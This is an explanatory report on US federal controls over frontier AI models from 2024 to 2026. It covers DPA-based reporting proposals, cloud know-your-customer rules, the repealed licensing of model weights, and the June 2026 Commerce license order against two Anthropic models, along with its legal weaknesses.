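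BIS had to show that information about dual-use foundation models was relevant to defense production. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and would need the strongest models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build such models, in case it had to encourage more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because a failure in a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also argued that the defense industry had to prepare for hostile states and terrorists who might use the models.

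The early criticism came largely from prominent Republican officials, who thought the order stretched the DPA, a wartime production law, to regulate a civilian industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, made a similar case in its comment on the draft. According to Bullock's summary, the group regarded the DPA as an emergency statute that the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes not directly tied to defense production. President George H.W. Bush had raised a related concern when he signed a renewal of the act in 1992, objecting that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses.

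Bullock replies that the objection is reasonable on policy grounds but legally weak. Nothing in the act limits surveys to one occasion, and Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Bullock also quotes a 2021 paper by the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who expected a fight over using section 705 on AI companies but called the authority "strong". Presidents of both parties have used the DPA well outside the arms industry, for example to supply California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. The Congressional Research Service also cites baby formula deliveries.

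These precedents offer limited support because they relied on other parts of the DPA, which were used to prioritize orders for gas and baby formula. They show that presidents read the act broadly, not that section 705 supports a permanent reporting system. The wording of section 705 is a better argument. It gave BIS a strong basis for asking who could build advanced models and how well they protected them, since ordinary industrial surveys cover similar matters. Questions about self-replication or terrorists' use of biological weapons were harder to justify under that wording, because they concern the model more as a threat to defend against than as a product the military might buy. The inclusion of "homeland security" in the definition probably gives those questions some support, but no court ever had to decide the issue.

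The companies with the best standing to sue did not seem eager to do so. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic's comment asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted standardized questions limited to national security, and a promise that the government would use the answers only to verify that safe and reliable AI remained available. That promise would have restricted how the government used the answers internally, whereas section 705(d) restricts what it may publish.

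Under the draft rule, BIS would have relied on each company's own account of its models. Some commenters wanted BIS to hear from more people. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outside parties could report.

Criticism of the DPA's growth has continued since the AI proposal ended. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) describes the DPA as a general tool of presidential economic intervention, but mainly criticizes subsidies to favored industries.

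### What the revocation did

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked other Biden-era orders.

The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect the reports, along with the interim thresholds. It did not cancel a quarterly reporting duty, because that duty had only been proposed and no company had ever owed a quarterly report. Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, came out the following month. xAI had probably been training it while the order was still in force, and the six-month look-ahead would have alerted the government to that kind of project.

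BIS appears to have abandoned the proposal without formally withdrawing it. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* listed only the September 2024 proposal, with no final rule or withdrawal notice. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not mention the proposal among the planned, completed or withdrawn rules in its selective summary of Commerce's 2025 regulatory agenda. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 also omits it from BIS's priorities, which are copper tariffs, drones and a new export framework for AI. BIS could in theory still finish the rule, but it would need a new justification for the parts it took directly from Order 14110.

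BIS could probably send AI developers another one-time survey on the same basis as in January 2024, before it had proposed any rule. Section 705 and the delegation in Order 13603 did not depend on Order 14110, and the Commerce Department still lists industrial surveys among BIS's programs. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on the obstacles to 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America. But companies have no standing duty to report to BIS without being asked. For now, the federal government relies on the voluntary framework of June 2026, while some states have made reporting compulsory.

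If the rule had been finalized, its October 15 reports would have fallen due in 2025 while the Defense Production Act, the law behind them, was out of force. The act lapsed in October and November of that year. Its latest extension came in a stopgap funding law, according to *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a bulletin from the trade association ASA. The House cleared that law on September 1, 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

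### The companion proposal for cloud providers

A foreign developer can rent chips in an American data center, train a model there and take the weights home. Under the September 2024 draft, a foreign company that did this from abroad would not have had to report it, although the owner of a large enough cluster would have had to report the cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already proposed a different solution on January 29, 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. That proposal covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service", companies that rent out basic computing resources over the internet.

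The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities, much as banks do. Commerce could restrict or prohibit access by certain foreign persons or by people in certain foreign jurisdictions. Providers would also have to report when they know that foreign persons are training large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Fenwick warned clients of significant civil and criminal penalties in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

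Order 14110 required the reports to include at least the foreign customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Its interim test for these reports was narrower than the one for developers. A run counted only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the order's size and network conditions, whereas a US developer had to report a model above 10^26 operations wherever it was trained. For customers of foreign resellers, the order also called for records of names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses from which they logged in. A US provider would have to cut off a reseller that refused to report training runs.

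Cloud companies objected that they might not know what their customers were doing. The industry group i2Coalition, in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked BIS to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their models. A provider can usually see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not necessarily what runs on them. A dishonest customer would sign a false certification. Still, a run of 10^26 operations takes so much chip time that a provider could notice which customers had rented enough to reach the threshold. Splitting the work among several providers would make those customers harder to identify.

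The proposal also had a different legal basis. *House Document 118-75*, President Biden's message to Congress about Executive Order 14110, ties the cloud provisions to an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. That let the president act under IEEPA, so the proposal did not depend on the DPA.

Only part of the proposed rule depended on Order 14110. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, BIS was also carrying out Executive Order 13984, which concerned foreign hackers' use of US cloud services. President Trump signed that order on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. Revoking Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but did not by itself revoke Order 13984.

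BIS has not finished this proposal either. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not enacted in a March 2025 copy. The proposal is also absent from the law firm's summary of the 2025 agenda and from Commerce's stated priorities for 2026. BIS instead turned to export licenses for rented computing power in its November 2026 rule.

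## The US license requirement for model weights, 2025 to 2026

While both reporting proposals were still pending, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a license requirement for model weights into the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, and until January 15, 2026, to meet its security conditions for storing weights abroad. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before either date.

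### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not a model's architecture (the design of its calculations). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that outsiders can often read about or reconstruct an architecture, but that it is useless without the weights. BIS also reasoned that producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. It already restricted sales of those chips to China, so a Chinese developer that could not train such a model had a reason to seek a copy of another developer's weights.

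The entry did not cover published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But BIS based the test on the number of operations a developer would need to match that open model, not on performance itself.

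If the published model used for comparison had been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 was exempt. One trained with 3 × 10^26 was not exempt, even if inefficient training had left it performing worse than the published model. Exporters could classify their own models, with help from BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

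A covered closed model remained controlled after fine-tuning, but the 25 percent allowance let companies do a limited amount of further training on large published models and export the results without a license. For example, a company could have started from a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, added 4 × 10^25 of its own, kept the result private and exported it without a license. If it had added 10^26, it would have needed one.

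### A worldwide requirement with an exception for allies

Exporters needed a license to send covered weights to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom, or to transfer them between companies within a foreign country. BIS thought a single leak could do permanent damage, for example if a terrorist group obtained the weights.

BIS would presume denial of a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside a list of 19 places. These were the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). BIS's explanation was inconsistent about applications for recipients from these places. One passage stated a presumption of approval, while another applied a presumption of denial to every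 application involving covered weights.

Most companies from the 19 listed places would not have had to apply for a license. License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception for covered weights, allowed exports to companies from those places at any site outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, subject to security conditions. AIA also required chip buyers to sign a certification, which went to BIS for large orders, but it had no such requirement for weights. Exporters of weights had to keep records of using AIA but did not have to notify BIS, so the government might not have known which covered models were abroad.

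The requirement also exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from the list. A US lab could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights, but sending a copy to China would still have required a license.

### Security conditions for storage abroad

To use AIA, an exporter had to make sure that the weights would sit in a facility that met three sets of guidelines:

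- *Buildings and general security.* The operator had to meet the federal government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud services and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. It also needed server rooms without windows, and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- *Protection of the weights.* The operator had to store them on machines that held no other organization's data and limit how fast information could leave through every connection.
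- *Staff.* The operator had to vet everyone with access. It had to refuse unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists and to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

Under the speed limits, if a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. For a two-terabyte weights file, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second, or one megabit per second. Many home internet connections are faster, so almost any general-purpose link to the machines would have had to be restricted in this way.

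None of these conditions applied to weights that stayed in the United States, because storing them there involves no export. The rule could therefore improve security at foreign sites, but it did little to prevent theft from American ones.

### One model in Japan and Poland

Suppose a US developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, more than enough to exceed the best open model. It wants to serve customers from one data center in Japan, which was on the list, and another in Poland, which was not on the list although it is a NATO ally. The table shows how the rule would have applied to the weights from January 2026 if BIS had enforced it.

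| Arrangement | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's own data center in Japan | No individual license under AIA, if the site met the security conditions |
| The developer's own data center in Poland | The same |
| A Polish company receives the weights in Poland | License needed, presumption of denial |
| A Polish company receives the weights at its site in Japan | License needed, presumption of denial |
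| Polish customers use the model over the internet | No license for the weights, which the customers never receive |

The nationality of the company holding the weights mattered more than the location of the data center. A US developer could store its model's weights in a Warsaw data center, but it needed a license to give a copy to a Polish company, and BIS would presumably refuse.

The developer also needed chips at both sites, and AIA covered those for Japan but not those for Poland. Another exception allowed up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year for the whole company. For more, the developer could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it equip data centers in many countries without separate licenses. A US company with this status could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country not on the list, and had to keep at least half in the United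 States. It could run its model in Poland and fine-tune it there within limits, but it could not train a new covered model there without BIS's permission.

### Foreign weights made with US chips

The license requirement for weights could have covered a French company training a model in France, which the proposed reporting rule would not have. It relied on a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain things made abroad with US technology. BIS had first used this approach for manufactured goods. For weights, it treated a data center as a plant and the chips and servers inside as the plant's major components. If those components were subject to the EAR, so were any covered weights that the data center produced. BIS had found that many foreign developers of advanced models used chips made with US technology, so few of the largest training runs would have fallen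 outside the rule.

The French company could have sent its weights to a German customer under AIA if the customer's site met the security conditions. It would have needed a US license to sell a copy to a Brazilian company, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial. The same would have applied if it had given the copy to the Brazilian company's Paris office, because the control covered transfers within a country. Training the model further on chips that the EAR did not cover would not have removed the requirement. The company could have avoided it by publishing the weights or by using no controlled chips for the original training.

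The rule claimed broad jurisdiction over software that might never enter the United States, and it would have been hard to enforce without the French government's help. BIS would have had some leverage, because a foreign developer that ignored the rule risked losing access to US chips.

### The warning to cloud providers

To address foreign companies that trained covered models on rented American computers, BIS added red flag 28 to its list of warning signs that exporters should look into before a transaction. The red flag applied to providers of computing services that helped train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would export the weights without a license, in which case the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

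The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one before exporting. The law firm Faegre Drinker summarizes the red flag as guidance for US providers whose customers are US subsidiaries of foreign companies. BIS also used that case in its explanation, but the red flag's wording covered any customer from a country not on the list.

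The red flag mainly made it harder for a provider to claim ignorance later. It did not ban the service or require a report to BIS. A customer could still lie about its plans, and the rule did not specify what evidence would have satisfied BIS.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS accepted that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that this would help them stay ahead of competitors. But it wanted the weights to spread in stages, so that the government could study the risks of each generation and developers could work out safety measures before copies were widespread. Meanwhile, foreigners would get most of the benefits through remote use, which the rule did not restrict. Remote users also have a harder time removing the developer's safeguards than someone who holds the weights.

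The weights requirement came in a package with worldwide licensing and country quotas for chips, and the chip provisions affected far more companies. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies over the rule's impact. The chip limits capped the industry's sales. By default, a country that was neither on the list nor under an arms embargo would have been allocated about 50,000 H100s for ordinary licenses through 2027, although validated end users could receive more.

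The list of 19 places gave allied governments an obvious reason to object, because it left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria. A company in Berlin could have received weights without a license, while its competitor in Warsaw faced a presumption of denial. This was a strange division for a security measure to make, since companies and their data move freely within the EU's single market. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in the common interest, but it published no country-by-country assessment with the rule.

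The Trump administration, too, criticized the rule as a whole. The Commerce Department called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said they would have had severe effects on industry, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. In the statements GAO cites, Commerce made no separate case against licensing weights. The requirement seems to have ended mainly because it was in the same rule as the chip quotas.

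### Eighteen months on the books

Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the research company Kharon, this was 48 hours before most of the rule's obligations would have begun, and BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, aimed more narrowly at China. In the web version of its announcement, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version it said it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered because an agency normally has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one. BIS had not done so, so ECCN 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

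In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can reject them. Commerce argued that it had done no more than announce the start of a process and explain how it would use its enforcement discretion.

GAO accepted the first half of this argument in its decision of May 12, 2026, because the planned repeal had not happened. But it found that Commerce's refusal to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a final decision that applied to everyone and removed real obligations. GAO contrasted the refusal with a 12-month grace period for student loans, during which borrowers still owed their payments and knew that penalties would return. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact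 on the marketplace", which made it hard to present the decision as an internal matter. GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, and that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

The decision did not force Commerce to start enforcing the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make compliance decisions based on risk. A developer that gave covered weights to a Polish company in early 2026 had a public promise that Commerce would not enforce the rule against it, but the regulations still required a license and the administration could change its mind. Developers that kept their weights at their own sites abroad could avoid this risk by meeting AIA's security conditions, which would keep them in compliance whether or not Commerce enforced the rule.

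BIS took several attempts to finish the repeal. It sent a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), which noted that BIS's official agenda for spring 2025 mentioned rescinding only "portions" of the rule's changes. BIS withdrew the final rule about two weeks later, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS still promised in its plan for 2026 to formally rescind the rule by September 30, the end of the fiscal year, but BIS missed that date by seven weeks.

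### What remains after November 2026

BIS formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that created its new control on data centers serving Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the repeal as formalizing the agency's May 2025 announcement and confirms that the agency never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also removed the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and several license exceptions.

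Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the 2025 rule that BIS kept, both about chips:

- License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau receive advanced chips in order to develop, produce or store such items, but not to train AI models.
- The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies whatever their destination, so certain foreign-made chips are subject to the EAR even when they are going to a friendly country. Whether a particular shipment needs a license is a separate question.

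The US control list no longer has an entry for AI model weights (formerly 4E091). The foreign direct product rule for weights covered only items in that entry, so it no longer applies to anything. Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, presumably as EAR99 items, so most exports need no license. A developer would still need a license to send weights to a company on the Entity List or for a prohibited end use, and BIS can still impose a license requirement on a single company by letter.

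## The June 2026 license order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, five months before the repeal, Commerce used its power to control a single company by letter. It told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license to export either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone in response, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

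### From launch to shutdown

Mythos is unusually good at finding security holes in code, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards to limit hacking. Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model only to a small group of partners since April. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls once before, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off when Anthropic revoked that access.

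Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 but released only Fable 5 to the general public. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then told the government that its researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained and released it four days later. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required a license before any foreign national anywhere could access the models, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that the requirement covered exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed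 exports of both models, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic could apply for licenses through the online portal that other exporters use. The requirement had no end date and would last until Commerce sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

Under Lutnick's order, US citizens and green card holders could have kept using both models, so a shutdown was not required. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because giving access to a Canadian engineer at an Ohio company, for example, also required a license. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

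### How the order ended

The government and Anthropic negotiated for two weeks. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that their work had "yielded significant progress", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees and to "certain trusted partners" on an attached list, including those partners' foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The full license requirement still applied to Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

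Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the models, since Mythos 5 had a limited set of known customers and anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The arrangement also meant a cabinet secretary was deciding which companies could use an American product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company also had a release under government review, said extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers".

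Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models in a third letter, on June 30. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story, quotes Lutnick's account of what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
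- inform the government of any malicious activity.

Anthropic restored access on July 1, after adding new safeguards against cyber misuse, according to MeriTalk.

The commitment on future models is the broadest, because it covers products that did not exist when Commerce imposed the order. The published wording does not specify, among other things, how soon Anthropic must report malicious activity or how serious the activity has to be. It is also unclear how Commerce would enforce these promises. BIS can punish a company for breaking license conditions, but Anthropic no longer needed a license after June 30, so the government's leverage is presumably the threat of another letter.

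The commitments overlap in substance with the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. That rule went out for public comment and would have covered every developer above a threshold, whereas only Anthropic accepted these commitments, and it did so while its main products were offline. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No federal statute required developers to get approval before releasing an AI model.

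### The dispute over the risk

Lutnick based the order on an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would use or obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026). In public, officials talked more about Anthropic's behavior. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account. As Rozenshtein summarizes it, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

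Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It called the bypass narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch.

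Anthropic also objected to the standard that one narrow failure of a model's safeguards justifies a recall. It suspected that no developer could make safeguards that never fail, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies. Its statement still supports letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

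Outsiders could not check some of the disputed facts, because Commerce published no evidence with its order. Even if Sacks's account is right, it fits the legal basis poorly. A company's refusal to cooperate may explain why officials lost patience, but the rule Lutnick cited depends on the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. If other public models had the same ability, restricting one company's models would not have reduced that risk much. The government had a better case if Fable 5 could do considerably more than they could once someone got past its safeguards.

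### Interim controls on emerging technologies

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which tells the Secretary of Commerce to set controls on emerging and foundational technologies. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly had is-informed letters in mind. The difficulty is that the provision applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which lays down a process:

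1. The president leads a regular interagency effort with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and other agencies. They look for technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not already cover.
2. The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments, and advice from Commerce's advisory committees.
3. They consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread.
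4. The public gets notice and a chance to comment.

The Secretary then decides how strict the controls should be, considering which countries the US already restricts, who might use the technology, and how they might use it.

Commerce has not shown that it took Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through these steps, and three days would hardly have been enough time. It could argue that interim controls exist so that the government can act before a slow process ends. It could also cite BIS's November 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. But that list named broad fields of research, and asking for comments on a field does not amount to identifying a particular technology as essential to national security.

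The wording favors the stricter reading. Section 4817 presents interim controls and published regulations as two ways of controlling technology that the government has already identified. A letter could therefore replace the regulation, but the government would still have to identify the technology first. The comment period also looks deliberate, because ECRA exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public, but Congress still required consultation for emerging technologies.

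Treating the models as "technology" raises two further problems. ECRA defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified the items for which the models were supposedly necessary. The law firm also thinks this may be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

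The other problem is an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films, which Congress wrote into the emergency powers act (IEEPA). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lack this limit. They generally do, but section 4817(b)(4) bars the Secretary from using that section's power on technology that the IEEPA exceptions describe. Commerce would therefore face the exception if it relied on section 4817. No court has decided whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials.

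### The military-intelligence rule

The other authority was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the agency can tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. This rule is much easier to use than section 4817 because it covers any item subject to the EAR and requires no interagency process or comment period.

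It is also narrower because it concerns the military intelligence of ten countries: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. The end users are intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A different section of the EAR covers other government intelligence agencies. The June order nevertheless applied to every foreign person.

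Commerce's best argument for a worldwide order relies on the words "wherever located", which BIS applies to the ten countries' military intelligence services. A GRU officer could open an account in Vienna under an Austrian name, or pay an Austrian to do it. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, let alone their employers, so any foreign account might have belonged to such an officer. BIS also has to show only a risk of diversion, not that diversion has happened. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding that risk.

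This argument is too broad because it would apply to almost any product. A GRU officer can also buy a laptop in Vienna without the manufacturer knowing. If that were enough, BIS could use section 744.22(b) to require licenses for worldwide sales of any useful consumer product, and the list of ten countries would not limit its authority. The rule also refers to "specific" exports. Just Security notes that is-informed letters about chips have normally concerned dealings with particular counterparties, and it calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

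Commerce's restriction is hardest to justify for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company knew who they were, so uncertainty about users' identities could not justify cutting off a French researcher in its San Francisco office, for example. Commerce would have needed some reason to think that the researcher might pass the model to one of the ten countries. Rozenshtein adds that restricting staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The June 26 letter lifted the staff restriction for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5.

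Section 744.22 would probably support a narrower order, for example one that barred access from the ten countries and by known fronts for their military intelligence. The worldwide order looks weak because that section concerns only those countries. Section 4817 has no list of countries, but it requires a process that section 744.22 does not, and Commerce apparently skipped it. Both provisions apply only to exports and transfers, and BIS had long held that using a model on someone else's server is neither.

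Licenses offered little relief because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for sales to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but it would also have applied to a Canadian hospital seeking to use Fable 5, unless Commerce chose to treat such applications differently.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. They were the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asks for:

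- the legal authorities for the order, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public process in section 4817;
- the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, and the tests behind it;
- whether other models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same abilities;
- when the government first raised its concerns, and whether it gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem;
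- what would persuade Commerce to lift the order, and who would decide;
- whether other developers had received or would receive such letters.

They asked for answers by June 26. Lutnick's partial exemption came the same day. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. That is a good answer for section 744.22, which does not mention other agencies, but it does not address section 4817, which requires the agencies to identify the technology together before Commerce controls it.

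Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

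Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of writing rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models, but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so it was a customer, Legion LegalTech, that challenged the order in court. Legion, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington, DC. It asked the judge to vacate the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said that it had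 a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to building and running its platform.

Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow, and that the exception for informational materials protected the model. ECRA would have made the case harder to win because its exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act also covers the sections people normally use to challenge agency decisions. Legion therefore had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or broken some other law, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

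Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The firm still maintains that every company building on American AI faces the same risk of a sudden shutdown. The court never ruled on either of the two legal authorities Commerce cited, so Commerce could cite them again in another letter.

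An order that lasts a few weeks is hard to challenge in court. The developer has a strong reason to negotiate with the officials who can lift it, and a customer's case becomes less urgent once service returns. A longer order would have given a judge more time to rule.

### What a published control would change

BIS could have put a control on the public list. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. The "Y" stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. The series has covered a type of AI before. In January 2020, BIS used 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images and similar data.

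| | Letter of June 12, 2026 | 0Y521 entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply | Anthropic | Anyone exporting an item that fits the description |
| What it covers | Two models, by name | Items that meet a technical description |
| Publication | None by the government | Federal Register |
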